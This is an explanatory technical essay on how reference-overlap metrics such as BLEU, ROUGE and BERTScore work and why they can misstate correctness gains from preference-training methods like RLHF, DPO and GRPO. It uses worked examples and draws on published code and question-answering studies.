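# Why reference-overlap metrics mislead about gains from preference training

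## What do overlap metrics measure, and what is preference training?

An overlap metric automatically scores how closely a computer's answer resembles a reference answer that someone wrote in advance. Researchers built the first widely used overlap metrics for translation and summaries, and now also use them for many other kinds of text, including worked solutions in mathematics and science. Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training. People or other models judge which of two or more answers to the same question is better, and the training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide notice with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

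Some studies apply preference training to a model, find that its overlap scores have gone up, and conclude that it now reasons better. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the scores measure and what the training optimizes.

### Why solutions in free text are hard to grade

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but worked solutions are harder to compare. A correct one may take two lines or twenty, use symbols or sentences, and end in 0.5 where the reference solution has 1/2. A competent person can grade such solutions, but the work is slow and costs money.

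Machine translation faced the same problem first. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* that human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to know the effect of changes they made daily. They proposed measuring how close a machine's translation came to translations by professionals. They tested this metric on about 500 Chinese sentences from news stories, translated by three commercial programs and two humans. Across those five translators, the scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. Five data points are limited evidence, though the metric did detect a small difference in quality between two of the programs.

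Papineni and colleagues said the score needs to match human judgement only on average over a test set, and warned that scores for single sentences will often differ from it. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". They expected such differences in style to cancel out because the references came from several translators with different habits. They thought one reference per sentence might be enough, provided the references did not all come from the same translator. A benchmark of worked problems often has only one reference solution per problem, all written in the same house style, so there is little reason to expect the differences to cancel out.

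The idea still spread quickly. Papineni and colleagues suggested applying it next to summarisation and similar tasks. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin cited BLEU's success and took up the suggestion, noting that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large US evaluation of summarisation systems, would take over 3,000 hours of human work. Later metrics, such as BERTScore, were used for a wider range of tasks. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a procedure that counts an answer to a factual question as right if its BERTScore similarity to the stored answer passes a threshold. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses BERTScore to score descriptions of traffic scenes, and *COMPASS* (2026) adopts it for a framework of AI agents on the grounds that it is closer to human judgement than BLEU or ROUGE.

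### What each metric counts

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are n-gram metrics. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and a token is roughly a word, number or symbol.

BLEU starts from precision: the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain counting breaks down at once, since the answer "the the the the the the the" would earn full marks against "The cat is on the mat". Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count, so that a word earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, and the seven repetitions get 2/7. The clipped precision for n-grams of length *n* is

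$$p_n = \frac{\sum \text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(\text{n-gram})}{\sum \text{Count}(\text{n-gram})}$$

with both sums running over the n-grams of the answers. A two-word answer such as "of the" could still score perfectly, so the metric multiplies the geometric mean of the precisions by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

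Here *c* is the total length of the answers and *r* is the total length of the references. BLEU rewards an answer for using the reference's words and phrases, adding few others, and being at least as long as the reference. Every token that isn't in the reference lowers the precision, whether it is part of a mistake or a helpful extra step. A score means little by itself because it depends on the number of references. One human translator scored 0.26 against two references per sentence and 0.35 against four.

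Lin's ROUGE leans the other way, towards recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the answer. ROUGE-N counts n-grams. ROUGE-L, the version most relevant to worked solutions, finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference *X* of *m* tokens and an answer *Y* of *n* tokens,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

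With β = 1, the score *F* weighs recall and precision equally. The Document Understanding Conference set β so high that only recall mattered, which meant that adding words to an answer could never lower its score.

Lin illustrates the metric with the reference "police killed the gunman". The answer "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. The ranking is right, but the second answer still gets half the maximum score despite swapping killer and victim. Lin checked ROUGE against human scores for content coverage, for which judges estimated how much of a human-written summary each machine summary contained. The human scores therefore also measured resemblance to a reference. This works reasonably well for summaries, since their purpose is mostly to cover the content.

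Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU ignores recall and can be meaningless for a single sentence, because the geometric mean falls to zero as soon as one of the four precisions does. Their metric pairs up individual words, first where they are identical, then where they share a stem ("computer", "computers"), then where a dictionary lists them as synonyms. It combines precision and recall with nearly all the weight on recall, and takes off up to half for scattered matches:

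$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right)$$

In METEOR, a chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. On Chinese-to-English translation, the correlation with human ratings of whole systems was 0.82 for BLEU and 0.96 for METEOR. METEOR was designed to also match human ratings of single sentences, but there its correlation averaged only 0.33 on the Chinese data and 0.35 on the Arabic data. These correlations were higher than those of plain word precision and recall, but METEOR is still a weak guide to whether any one translation is good.

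The other family of overlap metrics uses embedding similarity. It replaces the comparison of words with a comparison of vectors, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from a failure on paraphrase. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both put "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives every token a vector that depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself. It then matches each token greedily, which means that every token takes its most similar counterpart in the other text regardless of what the other tokens have taken. With reference vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and answer vectors $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, all scaled to length 1,

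$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 363 translation and image-captioning systems, the scores agreed with human judgements more closely than existing metrics did.

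Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where *s* is the raw score and *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling doesn't change rankings, but it makes gains look larger. If *b* were 0.85, a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 would become a rise from 0.33 to 0.40. Comparing gains across studies therefore requires knowing which version each study used.

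Another method takes less computation because it gives the whole text a single vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages the token vectors of each sentence and compares two sentences by the cosine of their averaged vectors **u** and **v**, $\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v} / (\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert)$. The main tests used pairs of sentences that people had rated from 0 to 5 for relatedness of meaning, and the basic model reached an average rank correlation of 0.75. A further test, closer to reasoning, used arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. The correlation was 0.74 when the model was trained on all three topics, but 0.51 when it was tested on a topic absent from training. The raters in these tests did not judge whether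 the sentences were true.

### One problem under several metrics

Two resistors, of 2 and 4 ohms, sit in series across a 12-volt battery. What current flows? Suppose that the reference solution is:

*The total resistance is 2 + 4 = 6 ohms so the current is 12 / 6 = 2 amperes*

The reference has 20 tokens. If a model reproduces it exactly, except that the last number is 3, the answer is wrong. Its longest common subsequence with the reference still has 19 tokens, so ROUGE-L is 19/20, or 0.95. For BLEU, the changed token prevents matches for one of the 20 single tokens, two of the 19 pairs, two of the 18 triples and two of the 17 runs of four. The precisions are therefore 19/20, 17/19, 16/18 and 15/17. Their geometric mean is 0.90, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the two answers have the same length. METEOR is also 0.95.

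Let another model write:

*Ohm's law gives I = V/R With R = 6 Ω and V = 12 V I = 2 A*

This is correct and also has 20 tokens. The longest subsequence it shares with the reference is "= 6 12 = 2", which is five tokens long, so ROUGE-L is 0.25. For BLEU, 5 of its 20 single tokens, 2 of its 19 pairs and none of its triples match the reference, so the unsmoothed score is zero. Many implementations avoid this by adding a small amount to empty counts. METEOR is about 0.2 if it counts only exact matches.

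We can't calculate BERTScore or the cosine of sentence vectors by hand, because both depend on the model that supplies the vectors. Both should penalize the symbolic answer less, because "Ω" and "ohms" presumably have related vectors. The wrong answer still has the advantage, because nineteen of its twenty tokens match the reference exactly, in nearly identical contexts, and the one token that makes it wrong contributes only a twentieth of the average.

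The example is extreme, and a test set of hundreds of problems would contain milder cases in both directions, but it shows why these metrics are poorly suited to mathematics. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) train models with BLEU as the reward. They found that on real chat prompts BLEU worked well for writing and code but poorly for mathematics and reasoning, and they suspect this is because equivalent expressions look too different.

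### How preference training works

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers by raising the probability of each token given the ones before it. SFT therefore has nearly the same target as an overlap metric, and overlap should rise if the training answers resemble the reference solutions in style.

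Preference training normally comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a sequence that became standard: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the mathematics in one notation. For a question *x*, the SFT model produces two answers, and a labeller marks one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. A reward model is a network $r(x,y)$ that gives any answer a number. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, links these numbers to the labeller's choices:

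$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the question to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the trained model. So no particular reward value means "correct". If both answers in a pair are wrong, one is still labeled as preferred, and the reward model learns from whatever set it apart.

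The next step is to adjust the language model, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer *y*, so that its answers earn high rewards without straying far from the SFT model $\pi_0$ it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\, \Vert\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$ over the answers that the new model writes, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets its weight. Papers usually call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", which is unrelated to a reference solution. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training can lead the new model to write odd text that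 scores well but that nobody likes, or to produce only one kind of high-scoring answer.

Two reinforcement learning algorithms do most of this work. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write answers, estimates for each token an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ (how much better things turned out than expected), and makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) states the objective compactly:

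$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. If ε is 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping because maximizing the objective without it would lead to excessively large steps. To estimate the advantage, PPO needs a second network that predicts future reward.

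Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. If one answer in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the rewarded answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The objective keeps PPO's clipped ratio, and the full version, which *EFRame* (2025) writes out, also keeps the KL penalty. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the decisive step and the friendly opening line of a successful answer both become more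 likely. Distinguishing which of them mattered requires training over many groups.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned round, the equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

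$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the question and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that needs nothing except the preference pairs and the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

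Minimising the loss widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss constrains only this gap, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops faster.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same algorithms, but the reward comes from a rule or program that checks the answer, such as whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR under that name as a last stage after SFT and preference tuning. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness and discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since such a group has no better and worse answers to compare. It also drops the KL penalty so the model can explore more freely, as does *AgentMath*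 (2025). *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty as well.

You therefore can't tell what a method rewards from its name alone. DeepSeekMath ran GRPO with a learned reward model, but built that model's training data by checking whether answers were right. Its comparison of methods also treats DPO as training on pairs that a rule has sorted by correctness. Preference training on such pairs has much in common with RLVR. It differs from training on the choices of readers who did not check the arithmetic, though a study's abstract may call both DPO.

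Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that even ideal preference labels leave out information, because a ranking gives the order of two answers but not the size of the gap. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the result can therefore be far below the best attainable, no matter how many noiseless comparisons are collected. They expect this to most affect robust but untidy habits, such as going back to check a step, which often make an answer look worse than a clean, direct one. Lambert similarly summarizes current practice by saying that preference tuning mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, while RLVR improves performance where answers are checkable. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and the size of the capability gain has to be measured.

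### What a "gain" can mean

After preference training, a model's answers may be closer to the reference solutions, more often correct, or better reasoned, meaning that each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The resistor problem shows how these differ. A third answer, "The current is 4 - 2 = 2 amperes", is correct only by luck, since it subtracts one resistance from the other for no reason.

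| Answer | ROUGE-L | BLEU (unsmoothed) | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wording, ending in 3 amperes | 0.95 | 0.90 | wrong | sound until the last division |
| Ohm's law in symbols | 0.25 | 0 | right | sound |
| "The current is 4 - 2 = 2 amperes" | 0.41 | 0 | right | invalid |

ROUGE-L ranks the only fully satisfactory answer last. A checker of final answers does better, but it cannot distinguish the sound solution from the one that reached the right answer by luck. Zhao and colleagues mention both kinds of mismatch between reasoning and answer as familiar difficulties in training: faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and mostly correct reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

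Even "more often correct" can describe different kinds of improvement. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning raised the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts was right, but not the share on which at least one attempt was right. The researchers inferred that the training had made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, without improving its fundamental abilities. That is a real gain in correctness for a user who asks once, but a study that reports only overlap has not shown even this kind of gain.

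## Do overlap scores separate correct answers from wrong ones?

Overlap could still be an easily computed stand-in for correctness if correct answers usually scored higher than wrong ones. Researchers can check this wherever they can judge correctness without relying on the wording of the reference solution. They can run programs to test them, and can ask people to judge answers to short factual questions, or use a language model whose verdicts they have compared with people's.

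Several of these studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher.

### Programs

Two programs can share little text and still do the same thing, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. The reference solution compares neighbouring numbers with a "greater than" sign. One candidate copies the reference but replaces that sign with an equals sign, which is an error in Python, so the program doesn't run. Its BLEU score is 0.961. Another candidate works,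 but it uses different variable names and stops early once the list is in order. Its BLEU score is 0.204.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. They computed each program's BLEU score against the reference solution, then plotted working and failing programs separately for each problem. In the four randomly chosen problems they show, the two distributions overlap considerably. They also report that failing programs often scored higher than working ones, and conclude that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs. We can't tell from four plots how much information BLEU carries, but no cutoff would have cleanly separated the working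 programs from the failing ones in these problems.

Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, found that BLEU scores also overlapped for correct and wrong circuits written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They took 156 problems from a teaching website, simulated each circuit that a model proposed, and compared its output signals with those of the reference circuit. This evidence is even more limited, since they plot BLEU scores for only two problems and one model.

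One response was to build a better overlap metric. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) averages four scores. The first is ordinary BLEU, and the second counts single tokens but gives keywords such as "return" five times the weight of other tokens. The third measures how much of the reference's syntax tree reappears in the answer. The fourth does the same for data flow, the links that show where each variable's value comes from. To show why data flow matters, the paper gives the example of a function that should return *y*, the mean of a list, but returns *x* instead. BLEU gives the faulty version 95 out of 100 and the syntax match is perfect, so only the data flow differs.

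Dong and colleagues collected programs that several models had written for problems from three benchmarks. They ran each program on its problem's tests, more than 100 on average, and correlated each of these metrics with the share of tests passed. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the programs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. CodeBERTScore is BERTScore with vectors from a model trained on code.

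| Metric | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| CodeScore | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Dong and colleagues' metric, CodeScore, is a small language model trained to predict test results from the task description, the reference solution and the program. It doesn't measure resemblance, and its much higher correlations suggest that a program's text contains much information about correctness that overlap metrics don't use. The level of a score can also mean little. On APPS-Eval, the programs averaged 0.86 on BERTScore but passed 18 per cent of their tests.

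Only about 0.1 per cent of the test programs in APPS-Eval passed every test, compared with 8 per cent in MBPP-Eval and 16 per cent in HE-Eval. These correlations therefore mostly describe how well a metric ranks wrong programs by how wrong they are, which is related to separating correct programs from wrong ones but isn't the same task.

Ren and colleagues report far higher correlations for the same kind of metric. They had people familiar with the languages rate programs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). CodeBLEU's correlation with these ratings was 0.97 to 0.98, and BLEU's was 0.92 to 0.97. But they compared the average scores of whole systems, and averaging removes most of the noise in single scores, as it did for METEOR on translations. They also had only three or four systems per task, so a metric could correlate highly with the ratings by doing little more than putting those few systems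 in roughly the right order.

In their bug-fixing results, the three systems had BLEU scores of 90.4, 91.4 and 92.8 out of 100, and average ratings of 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5. The systems rank in the same order on both measures, but all three were poor at the task despite their high BLEU scores. A fixed function is nearly identical to the buggy one, so a system that returned its input unchanged would presumably have scored well too.

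Studies of preference training compare whole models, so they depend more on the reliability of average scores than on that of single scores. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) asked how far apart two models' scores must be before programmers would agree that the higher-scoring model is better. They used CoNaLa, a set of mostly one-line Python solutions from the question site Stack Overflow, and Hearthstone, in which each program describes a card from a computer game. Programmers rated the outputs from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Because the researchers had only five models for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone, they created artificial ones by replacing up to 30 per cent of a model's answers with better or worse answers to the same problems.

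On CoNaLa, none of the six metrics tested reliably matched the programmers' verdict, at a 95 per cent standard, when two models were less than five points apart on a 100-point scale. BLEU needed an even larger gap, because it still disagreed with the programmers on 12 per cent of pairs at differences of five to ten points. On Hearthstone, the general recommendation is a gap of at least two points. ROUGE-L met the 95 per cent standard, but BLEU disagreed with the programmers on 27 per cent of pairs even when the gap was four points or more. All the Hearthstone variants derive from the same two models, so these pairs are far from independent.

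The problem is clearer in the study's real models than in its artificial ones. Codex and the best version of tranX, a smaller model, had almost the same BLEU score on CoNaLa, 33.0 and 33.1. But programmers' ratings, converted to a 100-point scale, were 60 for Codex and 40 for tranX. Codex had seen only three examples from the dataset in its prompt, whereas tranX had trained on it. tranX probably matched Codex's BLEU score, despite solving fewer of the problems, because it had learned how the dataset's solutions usually look.

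Evtikhiev and colleagues still defend automatic metrics for some purposes. Writing good tests takes work, and each new language or domain needs its own. Tests also give zero to both a useless program and one that a developer could fix in seconds, while a similarity score might distinguish them. Tests are also imperfect. On APPS-Eval, Dong and colleagues found that the original benchmark's 13 tests per problem had a correlation of only 0.41 with their extended set of 181, though this was still more than twice the correlation of any overlap metric on the same data.

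These measurements date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the models were weak by current standards. Codex, for example, solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Stronger models make fewer and different mistakes, so the exact correlations may not carry over. The bubble-sort example doesn't depend on the model, though, since any programmer can write a working solution that looks unlike the reference.

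### Short factual answers

Overlap metrics should do better on short factual questions because there are few ways to write the answer. For example, the reference answer to when a novel was published is a single number. But language models often answer in full sentences, which add words that aren't in the reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem in research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements made by language models. To test a method for detecting hallucinations, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many label an answer false if its ROUGE-L score against the stored answer is below a cutoff such as 0.3.

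In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The stored answer is "1813", and the model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its 12 tokens matches, so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and ROUGE-L is 0.15. This score is below the cutoff, so the correct answer is marked false. In another example, the question is how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has. The model's answer is "23 episodes" and the stored one is "24 episodes". Precision and recall are both 1/2, so ROUGE-L is 0.5, which passes the cutoff, and the wrong answer is marked correct.

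The length penalty is easy to work out for stored answers of one token. If an answer of *n* tokens contains that token once, its score is

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{n}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

This falls below 0.3 once *n* reaches 6, so a correct one-word answer fails if the model puts it in a sentence of six or more words.

The researchers had three people judge each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. They compared the human verdicts with those from the ROUGE-L cutoff and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the stored answer. Agreement with the human verdicts was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the LLM judge.

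ROUGE-L caught nearly all the false answers (recall 0.957), but most of the answers it marked as false were correct (precision 0.401). The paper's introduction correctly says that ROUGE has low precision at identifying factual errors, but its account of the human study says that precision is high and that ROUGE misses many hallucinations.

The agreement figures also appear to be values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rather than percentages. All the published numbers are consistent with one set of counts, in which people judged 70 of the 200 answers false. The ROUGE-L cutoff marked 167 answers as false, 100 of them wrongly, and the LLM judge marked 91 as false, 24 of them wrongly. Each missed three false answers. On these counts, raw agreement is 48.5 per cent for ROUGE-L and 86.5 per cent for the judge.

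The researchers filled the sample with answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, because they wanted to study how ROUGE fails. The 0.142 therefore does not estimate how ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers, where agreement is presumably higher.

Another result in the same paper, however, shows that ROUGE separates right from wrong reasonably well among answers that one model writes to one kind of prompt. Across three sets of questions, the researchers compared each metric with the judge's labels for all answers, without fixing a cutoff. ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.88 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 on those from Mistral, so a correct answer outscored a wrong one more than four times out of five. BERTScore reached 0.77 and 0.73, and BLEU 0.62 and 0.68. The labels came from the LLM judge rather than people, but the two agreed fairly well.

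Comparisons are misleading when the kind of answer changes. The researchers asked each model every question using two prompts. The plain prompt contained only the question and a request for the briefest possible answer. The other added five examples of very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Seven". The table shows the percentage of answers each method counted as correct, first with the plain prompt and then with the examples.

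| Questions and model | ROUGE-L cutoff | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 24.2 → 28.1 | 43.2 → 29.2 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 7.8 → 20.9 | 39.0 → 35.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 20.2 → 22.0 | 25.0 → 18.3 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 5.8 → 16.0 | 25.3 → 22.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 58.8 → 63.7 | 71.1 → 69.4 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29.0 → 53.8 | 64.8 → 69.7 |

The examples raised accuracy in all six cases as measured by ROUGE-L, but lowered it in five according to the judge. Llama's losses come partly from refusals, which count as wrong and rose from 139 to 692 on NQ-Open. The disagreement is clearer for Mistral, whose accuracy on NQ-Open more than doubled according to ROUGE-L while the judge found slightly fewer correct answers. The model was not trained between the two measurements, but its answers had moved closer to the format of the reference answers.

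*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems when it compared BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore with expert ratings of answers to botanical questions. Some answers with high scores contained critical factual errors, and the metrics often misrepresented the quality of answers that paraphrased, used technical vocabulary or left something out.

### When the errors are not random

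A noisy metric can still be useful, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over a large test set, as Papineni and colleagues hoped for BLEU. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that mistakes no longer cancel out when they correlate with what a researcher wants to compare.

Their subject is methods for estimating how unsure a model is of its answer. A good method should report more uncertainty for wrong answers than for correct ones. If $g$ is the uncertainty of an answer and $h$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quality of the method is

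$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_i < g_j \mid h_i = 1,\; h_j = 0)$$

In practice, researchers replace the true label $h$ with one from a metric, such as ROUGE-L with a cutoff. If the metric's errors are independent of $g$, the measured AUROC becomes noisier and may shrink towards 0.5, but no method gains an unfair advantage. If the errors correlate with $g$, some methods will look systematically better or worse than they are.

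Answer length can create a correlation between ROUGE-L scores and uncertainty estimates, because ROUGE-L penalizes long answers and several uncertainty methods assign them higher uncertainty. For example, one method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so every extra token lowers the product. A long answer can therefore get both a low ROUGE-L score and a high uncertainty estimate even when it is correct.

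Santilli and colleagues tested eight such methods with four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed when they changed only how they labelled answers as correct. They also used the number of tokens in the answer as a baseline measure of uncertainty. It did well against labels from most overlap metrics but came last against labels from LLM judges.

*The Illusion of Progress* evaluates hallucination detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. When ROUGE-L supplied the labels, token count alone had an AUROC of 0.93, higher than any of the six published methods tested. With labels from the LLM judge, token count's AUROC fell to 0.63. One of the published methods, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper's headline "drop of 45.9 per cent" is this method's loss as a share of the lower figure. As a share of the original figure,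 the loss is 31 per cent.

Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers made them longer without adding information, yet after four repetitions measured detection performance on NQ-Open had risen from 0.85 to 0.96. By contrast, prompts with examples of short answers generally narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label. Averaged over the three question sets, one method's loss on Llama's answers shrank from 17 to 4 per cent. The improvement was smaller on Mistral's answers, where the largest loss was still 20 per cent.

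The same problem arises when a study compares a model before and after training. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and a metric accepts a share *s* of its correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. The metric will then report an accuracy of

$$m = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

If *s* and *f* stay the same, the change in *m* is $(s-f)$ times the change in *a*. The metric then understates the gain but gets its direction right, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But if training changes the style of the answers, *s* and *f* change too, and *m* can rise while *a* falls. Mistral's results on NQ-Open fit this description. If the judge's verdicts are correct and ROUGE-L accepted no wrong answers, the share of correct answers it accepted must have risen from 20 to 58 per cent when the prompt included examples. A larger test set would not correct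 this error, because it would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

The choice of cutoff adds to the problem. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers as correct or incorrect, then compared these labels with each metric's. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa between each metric and the four people. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86.

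| Way of labelling answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| BERTScore, cutoff 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine, cutoff 0.9 | 0 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine, cutoff 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall, cutoff 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore, cutoff 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |

Kappa was 0 because the cutoff gave nearly all the answers the same label. ROUGE-L and Sentence-BERT still contain some information, since both do much better with a lower cutoff. The best cutoff differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were, so researchers can't set one cutoff and reuse it.

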